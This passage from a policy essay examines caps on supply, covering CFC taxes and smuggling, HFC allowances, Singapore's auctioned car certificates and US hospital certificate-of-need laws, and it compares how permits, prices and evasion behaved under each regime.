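Hoerner, who studied the tax, concluded that it helped cut production well beyond what the treaty required. If so, the tax took the whole windfall in those years, as in the $1.37 example, and limited output more than the cap did. Some of the early reduction would probably have happened anyway, because companies that used CFCs knew a ban was coming and had reason to convert before it.

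The price climbed steeply once new production stopped.

| Date | Price of a pound of CFCs | Federal tax per pound |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | About $0.70 before tax | $1.37 |
| Early 1997, India or Mexico | Under $2 | None |
| Early 1997, US black market | $13 to $20 | $6.25 |

In 1997, a seller who bought at $2 and paid the full tax would still have had $5 to $12 left before transport and distribution costs. Anyone with legal stock from before the ban could earn that margin, and smugglers could earn it plus the tax they didn't pay.

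### Smuggling

Smuggling began before the ban because the tax alone made it profitable. In January 1995 a Miami grand jury indicted two people for importing 100 tons of CFC-12, a refrigerant used in car air conditioners. It was the first known case of its kind under the Clean Air Act, according to the Justice Department's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs*. By then CFCs were second only to cocaine among contraband entering the port of Miami, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that runs undercover investigations.

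Officials estimated that smugglers brought in 20 million pounds of CFCs in 1996, the Minnesota Daily reported. The journalist Sheff gave a figure of 60 million pounds over three years, with a street value of $1.5 billion. Both figures may come from the same official guess, since nobody could count what got through. Twenty million pounds a year was about 3 percent of the 670 million pounds of CFC allowances that EPA had based on 1986 levels. Even if smuggling had been three times as high, the cap would still have eliminated most of the trade.

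Smugglers bought CFCs in countries such as Russia, China and India and shipped them through Mexico and Canada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*. In Miami, they exploited the rules for goods in transit. Importers declared cylinders as cargo bound by rail for New York and then for export, but many containers went to local warehouses, the Inter Press Service reported. Shoppers also carried small quantities across the border. A customs official described a taco stand in Tijuana that sold one-pound cans of CFCs, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*.

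Legal supplies made smuggled CFCs hard to detect. The ban applied to making and importing new CFCs but not to selling or using those already in the country, which mechanics needed to repair older cars. Companies could also import used or recycled CFCs without allowances, and recycled material was exempt from the tax. Purified CFC-12 looks the same whether it came from an old refrigerator or a new factory, and it has no serial number as a registered machine gun does, so inspectors had to rely on paperwork. In November 1994 EPA proposed that importers of used chemicals supply more information, including a certificate from the exporting country.

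Price was sometimes a better clue. An EPA official warned buyers to avoid any refrigerant that cost less than the tax, then $4.35 a pound, according to the air-conditioning trade magazine ACHR News.

Operation Cool Breeze, a joint task force of federal agencies in Miami, seized more than a million pounds of CFCs, won 17 convictions and recovered $5.4 million from foreign accounts. Zagaris (1996), *Miami Person Pleads Guilty in Smuggling CFCs*, reports that one man pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving 285 tons after his extradition from Costa Rica. In January 1997 prosecutors announced charges against a dozen people in four states. Yet by then agents had seized only about 1.5 million pounds in all, or 2.5 percent of Sheff's estimate.

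The smuggling trade later shrank. EPA's *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to CFC Smuggling* (2000) describes a load of about ninety 30-pound cylinders hidden in a boat. That was less than half a percent of the 285 tons in the Costa Rica case, although single cases are weak evidence about the whole market. Seizures in Miami had also fallen, but customs officials thought smugglers might have changed their routes.

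The replacement of old equipment best explains a lasting decline in smuggling. Carmakers had switched to a new refrigerant by the mid-1990s, so each old car scrapped reduced demand for CFC-12. Enforcement alone would probably have kept moving the trade from port to port. Smugglers also moved on to the next chemical that governments restricted. ICE's *Miami man sentenced in illegal refrigerant smuggling operation* (2011) describes an 18-month prison sentence for importing $1.4 million worth of HCFC-22, a milder ozone-depleting gas that had replaced some CFCs.

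### Measuring the result in the air

The amount of ozone-depleting chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked in the early 1990s and has fallen since. In January 2023 a United Nations scientific panel reported that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. It expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFCs remain in the air for decades.

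The same measurements exposed the treaty's most serious known violation. CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, lasts about 52 years in the atmosphere on average. Scientists can therefore estimate the world's emissions without inspecting a single factory, using

E = ΔM + M / τ

where E is a year's emissions, M is the amount in the atmosphere, ΔM is how much that amount changed during the year and τ is the average lifetime. If nobody emitted any CFC-11, M would fall by about 2 percent a year. It falls more slowly because old foam and refrigerators leak.

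In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in Nature that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons, or a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. Old equipment was unlikely to have started leaking so much faster. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north, and air samples from Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

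The Environmental Investigation Agency then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted that they used CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

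This success depended on the gas mixing into air that anyone can sample, whereas smuggled guns or AI chips leave no such trace. Even so, emissions had been rising for about five years before anyone published the evidence, and foam made in that period will keep leaking the gas for decades.

### Why the producers changed sides

Unlike taxi owners, the companies that held most of the allowances came to support abolishing their own product. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, DuPont argued that governments should wait for better science before regulating further, because any ozone loss would be gradual. On March 4, 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining, and on March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

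DuPont later told Congress that it had acted on the science more than two years before the treaty required a phase-out. The timing supports this account, because the company's commercial interests can hardly have changed in three weeks. But the panel's report also changed the politics by making stricter rules look inevitable.

Critics point to what DuPont stood to gain. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* argued that the chemical industry had always planned to control the market for CFC replacements. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traced DuPont's position to its economic interests, combined with the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. A DuPont manager said that "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle" (MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*). CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international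 ban offered the few companies with alternatives a new and better market.

The science best explains why DuPont acted in March 1988, and profit best explains why it wanted a treaty that also bound its foreign competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its profits, so giving them up cost it little.

DuPont spent more than $30 million on CFC alternatives in 1988 alone, and Allied-Signal planned to spend over $250 million on CFC research over ten years. The Federal Trade Commission's economists had expected incumbents with valuable allowances to be slow to develop substitutes. The producers probably moved faster because the tax soon took the windfall that might have tempted them to wait, and because a cap headed for zero gave each of them a reason to have a substitute ready before its rivals did. They also escaped Tullock's trap, because nobody could expect a CFC allowance to last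 beyond the phase-out.

### The substitutes get a cap of their own

Many of the new products were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont eventually supported phasing them out too. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which cuts HFC production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036.

The HFC system copies the earlier one, with free, tradable allowances for existing companies. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021) based each company's share on its three highest years between 2011 and 2019, which helped companies whose business had shrunk. The consumption cap for 2026 is about 181.5 million tons, measured by warming effect, or roughly 60 percent of the baseline (EPA, 2025). It falls to about 30 percent in 2029. EPA says an allowance is not a property right, which weakens any claim for compensation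 if the rules change.

EPA set aside 7.5 million tons for 2022, less than 3 percent of the total, for companies it had missed and for new importers. Any unused part went back to the existing holders, according to AHRI (2023), the equipment makers' trade association. EPA's *HFC Allowances* shows that the importers that got in that year still receive allowances for 2027, so a single application made them continuing holders. The 2027 set-aside is only for makers of medical inhalers, and anyone else who wants to start importing must buy allowances from a holder. Inhaler makers did not apply for the 2026 set-aside, and EPA gave it to the existing holders (EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026)).

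EPA rejected Peter Williams's application for allowances in March 2022, and a federal appeals court dismissed his first challenge because he filed it more than 60 days after the decision. He sued again in December 2024 (Williams (2024)) and later challenged the 2026 allocation (Williams (2026), in *Petition for Review*). His case shows how much a short application window matters when it is the only way to get allowances for free.

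Enforcement relies partly on competitors. EPA publishes much of companies' production and import data so that rivals can spot cheating. When it revokes consumption allowances as a penalty, it shares them among the other holders, which gives them a reason to report what they find. EPA had also planned to ban disposable cylinders and track every container, but a federal appeals court struck down both measures in 2023.

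Illegal trade has returned with HFCs. In 2024 federal prosecutors brought the first criminal case under the new law, against a San Diego man who had driven HFCs across the border from Mexico and sold them online. The European Union has had a more serious problem since 2018, when it cut its HFC quotas sharply and prices soared. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that illegal bulk imports that year equaled about 16 percent of the legal quota. That is far above the 3 percent for American CFC smuggling, although the European figure compares imports with a quota that governments had already cut. In 2024 the EU decided to charge companies three euros per ton of quota, measured in CO2 equivalent, so the public would collect some of the scarcity rent.

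American policy has since loosened in limited ways, but the total number of allowances still falls on the schedule Congress set. A 2025 rule renewed priority access to allowances for five of the six uses that had it, according to EPA's *Regulatory Actions for Allowance Allocation and Reporting*. In May 2026 EPA gave companies more time to stop using HFCs in certain new equipment, including supermarket refrigeration. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to how EPA runs the program (Kurt (2026), in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

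Some of the strongest objections to the May rule came from industry. American manufacturers had already invested in equipment that met the old deadlines, and trade groups sued in June to restore those deadlines. By August they were asking the court to speed up the case (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). Eighteen states sued in July on climate grounds (SEJ, 2026, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*). Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, sued because it thought the rule should have gone further (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

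The rule will probably make allowances more valuable, because customers who keep buying HFC equipment will need the gas for years of repairs while the supply of new HFCs keeps shrinking. Allowance holders would collect the higher price, since Congress has not taxed HFCs as it taxed CFCs.

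## Cars in Singapore: permits that are auctioned and expire

The machine gun registry and the taxi medallion system both combine a cap with permanent permits that the government mostly gave away at the start. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the cap from the effects of giving away permanent permits. Singapore has capped the number of vehicles on its roads since 1990, but it auctions the permits, and each one expires after ten years.

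### How the quota works

Before 1990 Singapore restrained car ownership with taxes, including an import duty, a road tax based on engine size and a registration fee that rose with the price of the car. According to Koh (2004), in *Congestion Control and Vehicle Ownership Restriction*, the government added a quota because taxes had to keep rising with incomes, the increases were unpopular, and people who heard of a coming increase hurried to buy before it took effect.

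Since May 1990, anyone registering a new car has needed a certificate of entitlement, which the government sells at auction. Each certificate gives the right to use one vehicle for ten years. After that, the owner must either take the vehicle off the road or renew the certificate, according to the Land Transport Authority, which runs the system. A renewal lasts five or ten years and costs the average auction price over three months.

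The number of new certificates depends on how many vehicles leave the road. The formula in the Land Transport Authority's *Certificate of Entitlement (COEs) Quota for May 2026 to July 2026* (2026) starts with a quarter of the vehicles that owners deregistered in the previous twelve months. If owners deregistered 60,000 vehicles in a year, the next quarter's auctions would offer about 15,000 certificates. The formula allows the number of commercial vehicles to grow by 0.25 percent a year but allows no growth for cars. When an owner renews a certificate, the old car stays on the road and the auctions offer one fewer certificate.

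Auctions take place twice a month, with separate quotas for small cars, large cars, commercial vehicles and motorcycles, and an open category that can cover any vehicle. All winners in a category pay the same price, which Koh describes as the lowest successful bid. Dealers do most of the bidding and sell the car and the certificate together.

The quota slowed the growth of the vehicle population from 4.4 percent a year between 1975 and 1989 to 2.9 percent between 1990 and 2001, and made growth about half as variable from year to year. In exchange, prices became unpredictable, which is the trade-off Weitzman describes in comparing regulation by price with regulation by quantity. From December 1991 to February 1994, the motorcycle cap was too loose to matter. The government offered far more certificates than people wanted, and they sold for S$1 each.

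### Prices up to November 2026

The prices below are in Singapore dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The 2010 figures come from The Sunday Times' *The COE Story* (2016), and the January 2026 figures come from a personal finance blog post, The Financial Coconut's *The S$12.22 Billion COE Question*. The November results come from Wong (2026), *Mainstream cars see biggest drop for 2026 as record premium kills sales*.

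| Date | Price of a certificate |
|---|---|
| 1990 to June 2003 | S$22,334 on average, all categories |
| 1994 | Up to about S$100,000 |
| April 2010 | S$49,000 (open category) |
| December 2010 | S$64,900 (open category) |
| January 2026 | S$102,009 (small cars), S$119,100 (large cars) |
| November 4, 2026 | S$139,001 (small cars), S$132,334 (large cars) |
| November 18, 2026 | S$130,100 (small cars), S$125,600 (large cars) |

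The price on November 4 was a record for small cars. Dealers told Wong that it put buyers off, and two weeks later the price had its largest fall of the year. Even after the fall, ten years of driving a small car in Singapore costs roughly US$100,000, not counting the car, about as much as the permanent right to run a yellow cab in New York. The next auction closes on December 9.

Wong attributes the rise during 2026 to Chinese car brands, which offer good value and have drawn many buyers to the small-car category. Because the number of certificates is capped, cheaper cars push up the certificate price. A buyer with S$200,000 to spend who saves S$20,000 on the car can bid S$20,000 more for the certificate. If every buyer does the same, the certificate price rises by the full S$20,000. Chinese carmakers' low prices have therefore probably benefited the Singapore treasury more than Singapore's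 drivers.

### A cycle in supply

Certificates expire after ten years, so the number sold in one year affects the supply a decade later. In 1999 the government began to base the supply of new certificates on a forecast of how many vehicles would leave the road, instead of on how many had left the year before. This led it to issue too many certificates between 2005 and 2010, and the number of vehicles grew faster than planned. In March 2010 the government went back to using past counts, and certificate prices rose steeply as buyers anticipated the cut in supply.

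The glut and the cut both recurred about a decade later. For the quarter beginning in November 2019, the Land Transport Authority offered 20,498 certificates, as those from the glut expired. Four years later, as certificates from the lean years expired, the quota would have been about 10,900 if the agency had not added certificates early. The table shows how supply recovered. Its supply figures come from the agency's notices of October 2020, October 2023, October 2024 and October 2025, and from Wong (2026), in *COE quota*, for the latest quarter, and its revenue figures come from the Ministry of Finance's *Analysis of Revenue and Expenditure* (2026).

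| Year | Certificates offered, November to January | Revenue in the year from April |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 19,954 | S$2.30 billion |
| 2023 | 14,388 | S$4.49 billion |
| 2024 | 15,834 | S$6.38 billion |
| 2025 | 18,984 | S$8.66 billion |
| 2026 | 19,298 | S$9.42 billion (estimate) |

Revenue was low in 2020 partly because the government suspended the auctions for about three months during the pandemic. It has risen since 2023 because of both more certificates and higher prices. In the year that began in April 2025, certificates brought in 6.6 percent of the government's operating revenue and S$2.06 billion more than the government had forecast.

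The government has tried to flatten the cycle in three ways. It now averages deregistrations over twelve months, but in 2020 it counted only the latest three. In late 2023 it moved 3,509 certificates forward from the next expected peak, including 1,614 that the Land Transport Authority's *Further Increases in COE Quota for Categories A, B and C* (2023) added after the original announcement. In February 2025 it began raising the cap itself, by up to about 20,000 certificates over several years, which the Land Transport Authority justified by changes in vehicle use and a better road-charging system. For the quarter that began in November 2026, the agency brought forward no certificates for cars.

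### Speculation and limits on resale

At first, buyers could resell their certificates. Car dealers paid people to bid on their behalf and hoarded the certificates. Koh cites anecdotal evidence that distributors controlled more than two thirds of the bidding. In October 1991 the government stopped the resale of certificates for cars and motorcycles, but buyers could still resell certificates in the commercial and open categories.

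Dealers soon got around the ban with what people called the "double transfer". They used certificates they had won to register cars that had no buyer yet, and later sold the cars as almost new. Prices climbed again from January 1993 until late 1994. In early 1995 the government banned the resale of a new vehicle within three months of purchase, charged a fee for resale in the following three months and limited car loans. Prices then drifted down for more than a decade.

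The 1995 rules may not have caused the long decline, because Singapore also had a recession in 1998 and a glut of certificates from 2005. There is better evidence on the 1991 ban on resale, and it suggests that such bans do not make permits cheaper. *Auctions for Transferable Objects* (1992) found that the ban ended speculation but that prices rose in three of the four categories it covered. Dealers bid more because a dealer who lost an auction could no longer buy a certificate from someone else, and would lose the sale and pay to store the unsold car. Koh reviewed later studies and found no conclusive evidence that the ban lowered prices.

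Koh also modeled the choice between allowing and banning trade in certificates. In the model, dealers bid before they know how well their cars will sell. If trade is allowed, dealers whose cars prove popular buy more certificates from the others. The expected price of a certificate is the same under both rules, but trade leaves the market more concentrated. Trade is better for society as a whole if popular brands cost no more to supply than others, and can be worse if they cost much more.

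Large dealers gained market share even without trade in permits. The five leading brands' share of cars on the road rose from 57 percent in 1998 to 65.6 percent in 2002. Bidders had to deposit half the value of each bid. Some observers blamed the quota for driving out smaller distributors, although larger firms may have won customers for other reasons. An auction still leaves the market open to newcomers who can pay. Unlike someone who wants to run a yellow cab, the Chinese brands that became popular in 2026 did not have to buy out an incumbent first.

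### Complaints about fairness

Since the early 1990s, critics have said the system makes cars unaffordable for the middle class while enriching the state. During the 1990s, the South China Morning Post described public discontent over certificates costing S$35,000 to S$80,000.

The government auctioned certificates for small and large cars separately so that ordinary buyers would not have to bid against the wealthy. Koh examined the 106 auctions up to April 1999 and found that prices rose with car size, as intended, in only about half of them. In 13 percent of the auctions, the certificate for the smallest cars cost more than the one for the largest.

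The open category was the main reason. It received a quarter of the certificates freed up by deregistered vehicles, and buyers used them mostly for large cars. Between 1992 and 2002, about two large cars went on the road for every certificate reserved for large cars, compared with 1.2 small cars for every certificate reserved for small ones. The separate categories therefore restricted small cars more than large ones. The problem has returned in 2026. By October 21, the small-car price had exceeded the large-car price four times that year, according to AsiaOne's *Latest COE results 2026* (2026), and did so again in both November auctions.

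Koh discussed an alternative in which everyone bids in one category and each bid is a percentage of the car's value. If the winning bid were 150 percent, the buyer of a S$40,000 car would pay S$60,000 for the permit and the buyer of a S$200,000 car would pay S$300,000. The Land Transport Authority is now reviewing the categories and has proposed merging the two for cars and adding rebates and surcharges.

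An earlier attempt to widen ownership failed because of a loophole. In 1991 the government created a certificate for cars that people could drive only in the evenings, at weekends and on public holidays. Owners could buy a S$20 license to drive for a full weekday. Using such a car every day for ten years cost much less than an ordinary certificate, and the government abolished the scheme in 1994.

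Households also compete for certificates with fleets that rent cars to ride-hailing drivers. A rented car can earn fares all day, so its owner can spread the cost of the certificate over far more trips than a family can. When ride-hailing grows, fleets can bid more and the price rises for everybody.

### Comparison with a permanent permit

Auctioning permits and having them expire has not made cars cheaper, but it has changed who collects the scarcity rent, how much debt builds up against the permits and how easily the government can change the number of permits.

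In Singapore, the state collects most of the rent, whereas holders of medallions in 1937 and of machine guns in 1986 received it free. Certificate holders can still gain. For a driver who paid S$102,009 in January 2026, the certificate's remaining nine years had become more valuable by November. But that gain shrinks every month, and after ten years the driver has to pay the current price like everyone else. Tullock's trap requires a lasting gain that the first holder can sell, and a certificate offers little of that.

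Expiry also limits what people pay and borrow. At 5 percent interest, a ten-year certificate at S$130,100 costs the same as S$16,850 a year. By the valuation formula, a permanent permit with the same yearly value and no risk of abolition would sell for about S$337,000. Singaporeans borrow to buy cars, but lenders know the certificate will be worth nothing on a fixed date, so owners cannot keep refinancing against a rising price for decades, as medallion owners did.

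The government can therefore change the total at a bearable cost to recent buyers. Suppose it doubles the quota two years from now and the price halves. Someone who paid S$139,001 in November 2026 would have eight years left, for which they had paid about S$111,200. Replacing those years would cost half that, so they would lose about S$55,600. The loss is painful but limited, and it would be smaller for anyone who had bought earlier. New Yorkers who bought medallions in 2014 lost about nine tenths of the price. To reduce the total, Singapore only has to issue fewer certificates than expire.

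Selling permits gives the treasury an interest in keeping them scarce, as it did when New York auctioned medallions. Singapore's record is mixed. Its permit revenue has almost quadrupled since 2020, but the government has added certificates beyond the number set by its quota formula, and it expected a larger quota to raise revenue in 2026.

### Conditions that other countries lack

Singapore is a small island with two road crossings to Malaysia and separate rules for foreign cars. A car carries a number plate and is of little use off public roads, so an unregistered one is easy to catch. The low level of evasion is therefore weak evidence about how a cap would work on something small, portable or easy to copy, such as a refrigerant or a pistol part.

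People priced out of the car market also have a legal substitute, the railway. The government planned to spend S$13 billion on transport projects in the year from April 2025, more than its income from certificates, and much of it went to rail. Koh argues that the auction money helped make earlier lines possible, although it goes into the general budget. Without good trains and buses, the same quota would harm commuters more and probably meet more resistance.

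Singapore also charges drivers for using busy roads, so its light traffic is not evidence that the quota works. Koh instead judged the quota by whether it kept the number of vehicles near its target. It mostly did, except during the glut before 2010.

A ten-year term suits cars because they wear out, so a driver who replaces a car when its permit ends loses little. A company that has to build a factory or train staff before it can use a permit would risk much more at each renewal, and might invest less or demand a longer term. Singapore's experience cannot show how large these effects would be.

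## What these regimes have in common and where they differ

Singapore's car certificates and the American machine gun registry both limit the number of items, but the money went to the treasury in Singapore and to people who owned registered machine guns in May 1986 in the United States. The table compares the five regimes on the features that produced these different results.

| | US machine guns | New York taxi medallions | US controlled medicines | US CFCs | Singapore cars |
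|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the cap limits | Guns in private hands | Cabs that take street hails | Grams made per year | Yearly production and consumption | Vehicles on the road |
| Holders | Unknown number, with 175,977 guns in 2016 | Thousands, with 13,587 medallions | Registered companies | 5 producers and 8 importers | Every vehicle owner |
| How holders got permits | Registered by the 1986 deadline | Kept 1937 licenses, or bought at auction from 1996 | DEA rules on each application | Free, by 1986 volume | Auctions twice a month |
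| Can holders sell them? | Yes, with federal approval | Yes, with city approval | No | Yes, less 1 percent | For most cars, only with the car |
| Price effect | M16A1 rose from $500 in 1984 to tens of thousands | Over $1 million at the peak, about $100,000 now | Shortages, since quotas have no market price | $0.70 a pound in 1990, $13 to $20 on the 1997 black market | S$130,100 for a small car's ten-year permit |
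| Unlicensed supply | Illegal conversion devices | Unauthorized pickups, then legal app cars | Heroin, fentanyl, counterfeit pills | Smuggling, perhaps 3 percent of the original cap | Very little |
| Who gained | Owners in 1986 | Holders who sold before the crash, and the city | Companies with a sales record | The Treasury, through a tax | The treasury |
| Compliance inside the cap | Few prosecutions | Cabs neglected much of the city | Makers often stay below quota | Output fell below the cap | Dealers found ways around the resale rules |
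| Compliance outside it | Police recoveries of devices rose ninefold from 2019 to 2023 | Decades of illegal street pickups | Some people who misused pills moved to heroin | Smuggling heavy in the mid-1990s | Little evasion |
| Ever loosened? | No | Slightly, by 1,850 medallions | Yes, several times since 2025 | No, and twice tightened | Yes, from 2025 |

The last row suggests that a cap is easier to raise when nobody owns a permanent permit that a larger supply would devalue. American drug companies cannot sell their quotas, and Singapore's certificates expire. New York fits this pattern less well, since the city added medallions that competed with the existing ones. But the city sold the new medallions itself, and could charge more for them if it kept the total small.

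### Prices and unlicensed supply

Permit prices rose most where demand grew, buyers expected the cap to last, and no legal substitute existed. Machine guns met all three conditions. Taxi medallions met them until ride-hailing apps arrived, and then lost about 90% of their value. CFC allowances never became lasting assets because the cap was being cut to zero.

Singapore fits this pattern worst. Its permits expire and its trains are good, yet a ten-year certificate costs about as much as a New York medallion. The cap stays in place when a certificate expires, so drivers pay for scarcity again every decade. Whether a permit is permanent therefore explains its price better than it explains what users pay each year. The yearly cost depends more on demand and on how good the substitutes are, and the people still bidding for certificates are those for whom trains are a poor substitute for a car.

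Illegal suppliers did best with goods they could make or import cheaply and that inspectors could not tell from legal ones. Smuggled CFC-12 was chemically identical to the recycled kind, and counterfeit pills imitate real medicines. A car without valid plates, however, is easy to spot whenever someone drives it.

Gun conversion devices fit only half of this finding. They are cheap, but hardly any are legal, so an officer who finds one can be fairly sure it is contraband. They spread anyway because they sit on or inside an ordinary pistol, and an officer has to find them first. The important factor seems to be whether the illegal item is noticeable in normal use. The late surge in these devices also shows that a cap can exist for decades before a cheap way around it appears.

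### Defending the cap, keeping the rules and finding exemptions

Holders of valuable permits fight to keep the cap on permits, but they have rarely stopped a new technology that the cap doesn't cover. Taxi medallion owners lost in court, and by the time New York froze app-car licenses, app cars already far outnumbered cabs.

The CFC producers are the clearest exception, because they came to support abolishing their own product. DuPont earned little from CFCs and hoped to sell the replacements, while many medallion owners had nothing else to sell. The finding probably holds only where the permit makes up much of the holder's wealth.

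People with much to lose have mostly followed the rules. Registered machine gun owners are the clearest example, although the federal background check may explain their compliance just as well as the value of their guns does. People who never had a permit have no such asset to lose, so permit holders' compliance is weak evidence of how others behave.

New York's cabs fit this finding worst. The medallions became extremely valuable, yet drivers refused passengers and most cabs stayed in the richest parts of the city. One reason may be that many drivers leased their cabs, so the person who broke the rule did not own the medallion. Singapore had a different weakness, as car dealers used a "double transfer" that obeyed the resale ban but defeated its purpose.

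Exemptions tend to become the main way for newcomers to enter once a government stops issuing ordinary permits. By 2016 the exempt machine guns on the American registry outnumbered those that private individuals could buy, and nearly all of New York's new for-hire licenses now go to wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Singapore again fits this pattern least, because it issues new certificates at every auction, so a newcomer with enough money does not need an exemption.

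### How these cases came to be known

Five regimes are too few to establish any of this, and researchers know them well partly because they went badly wrong. Few people study caps that change nothing, because those caps produce no million-dollar permits, lawsuits or smugglers. Even the famous caps had little effect at times. New York owners let some 1,800 medallions lapse in the first years, and Singapore's motorcycle certificates sold for S$1 for more than two years. If most caps resemble those years, the table overstates the effect of a typical cap.

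Most of the cases also lack a comparison group, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the cap. The machine gun rules changed for the whole country on one day, so there is no state where the registry stayed open. The taxi researchers had to simulate a New York with more medallions. The best studies of drug supply compare states, but they examine a reformulated pill, not a quota.

Four of the five regimes, all but the taxis, limit a physical product that officials can count, weigh or even sample from the air. Their record on detection may therefore be of little use in predicting how well regulators could detect violations in services.

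### Hospital certificates of need as a check

American hospitals provide a partial check on all three problems. In most states, a provider that wants to open or expand a facility, or buy certain equipment, must prove to the state that the community needs it. These certificate-of-need laws spread for reasons unrelated to how well they worked. New York adopted the first in 1964. In 1975 a federal law threatened to withhold money from states without such laws, and within four years all but three had complied. Congress repealed the federal law in 1986, and eleven states had ended their programs by 1990. Researchers can therefore compare states that dropped the rule with states that kept it.

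Certificate-of-need laws are less restrictive than a cap because the state decides case by case and often approves applications. Reported approval rates range from 51 to 94 percent, depending on the state and who does the counting. Two reviews from 2026 reach different conclusions about the laws. *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), which had funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association, found a mixed record. *Certificate of Need* (Slivinski and Mitchell, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called for repeal.

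Most studies find that certificate-of-need laws keep competitors out. Courtemanche and Garuccio count sixteen that found fewer competing facilities or programs under the laws and four that found no clear effect. All fourteen studies of surgeries per hospital found more of them under the laws, as one would expect if patients have fewer places to go. The most rigorous evidence comes from Stratmann and colleagues, who studied six states that stopped requiring certificates for outpatient surgery centers. The number of centers per person rose by more than 40 percent, and by more than 90 percent in rural areas. A restriction much weaker than a closed registry thus had a large effect on entry, in a case that was not selected for being notorious.

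The evidence on price is much weaker. Eight studies have mixed results on whether the laws raise or lower prices, and none compares a state before and after a change in its law. Slivinski and Mitchell report that 60 percent of 45 statistical tests linked the laws to higher spending per service and 7 percent to lower spending. The two counts probably differ in part because they sort the same research differently. Courtemanche and Garuccio classify cost per patient as a measure of efficiency rather than price, and in that category ten studies found that the laws made hospitals less efficient and one found the reverse.

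Hospitals also cannot raise prices as freely as gun owners can. The government sets what it pays for its own patients, and private insurers negotiate. The finding on price therefore needs a condition, because scarcity raises prices only where sellers are free to charge more. Where they are not, users wait instead, as New York's taxi passengers did.

Hospitals don't seem to earn much more, either. The two best-designed studies of profits found that the laws reduced them, and hospitals in states with the laws had average operating margins of 5.1 percent in 2024, compared with 5.9 percent elsewhere. This is probably because the laws restrict incumbents too. Eight of ten studies found fewer beds or imaging machines per hospital. A permit that limits its holder's own output, as Canadian milk quota does, is worth less than one that only keeps others out.

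Hospital associations still defend the laws. Thomae (2026) reports in *Fixing NC's troubled hospital approval system* that North Carolina's hospital lobby wants to keep the state's version as it is. Slivinski and Mitchell take such opposition as implicit evidence that the laws raise what hospitals receive, but fear of a temporary loss would explain it equally well. After Pennsylvania repealed its law in 1996, incumbents' profits on heart bypass surgery fell, then recovered and ended higher than before. Hospitals may also fear that outpatient centers will take the most profitable patients and leave them with emergency care, which they cannot refuse. Research has not settled whether repeal puts weak rural hospitals at risk. Stratmann and colleagues found no sign of extra closures, but closures are so rare that their data could not rule out a doubling.

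Besides lobbying, incumbents in most states can object to a rival's application. Between 2019 and 2023, Kentucky denied 57 percent of applications that somebody formally opposed and 16 percent of unopposed applications that went through a full review. Incumbents presumably oppose the applications that threaten them most or look weakest, so the objections may not account for the whole difference. Sometimes an incumbent withdraws its objection after the newcomer promises to stay out of its territory, a bargain that antitrust law would otherwise forbid.

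Here too, supply appeared outside the rules, most of it legal. Horwitz and Polsky compared counties on either side of state borders and found 6.4 more MRI scanners per million people on the unregulated side. Some hospitals that could not get approval for a scanner used mobile ones that the rules did not cover. Early studies found that hospitals hurried to invest before the laws took effect, much as gun makers worked overtime in the spring of 1986.

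Evidence on quality helps separate the effects of limiting the number of providers from the effects of checking their standards. Of the six stronger studies of procedures that only hospitals perform, five found worse quality under the laws. For care that other facilities can also provide, five of seven studies found better quality, perhaps because the review keeps out unsafe newcomers. If so, a license open to everyone who met a safety standard could bring the same benefit without limiting the number of entrants.

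Conover and Bailey's *Certificate of need laws* (2020) reviewed 90 articles and concluded that the laws' costs somewhat exceeded their benefits, though the results were mixed. Later work has strengthened the case for repeal. Bailey and Shakya's *The Impact of Repealing Certificate of Need Laws on Healthcare Spending* used methods that allow for states repealing at different times, and estimated that repeal cut health spending as a share of the state's economy by 7.6 percent. This measure is imperfect because the share also falls if a state's economy happens to grow faster after repeal. Slivinski and Mitchell counted 42 before-and-after studies, of which only one found that repeal made things worse and 13 found that it left states no worse off. Courtemanche and Garuccio would count many of the "no worse off" results against repeal, because they think whoever wants to change a law should show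 that the change helps.

States have seldom repealed certificate-of-need (CON) laws outright since 1990, and New Hampshire was the last to do so, in 2016. Pressure for change now comes largely from outside the states. Cavanaugh (2026), writing in *CON Quarterly*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against the laws, reports that the federal government has tied part of a $50 billion rural health fund to states' promises to relax or end them, and that six states made such promises in their applications. Mississippi had something closer to a closed registry, a forty-year moratorium on certain new health facilities. Americans for Prosperity's *The Case Against CON* reports that a federal court struck down the moratorium in January 2026 and called its long application "irrational".

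## How frontier AI models are licensed in 2026 and what a cap could limit

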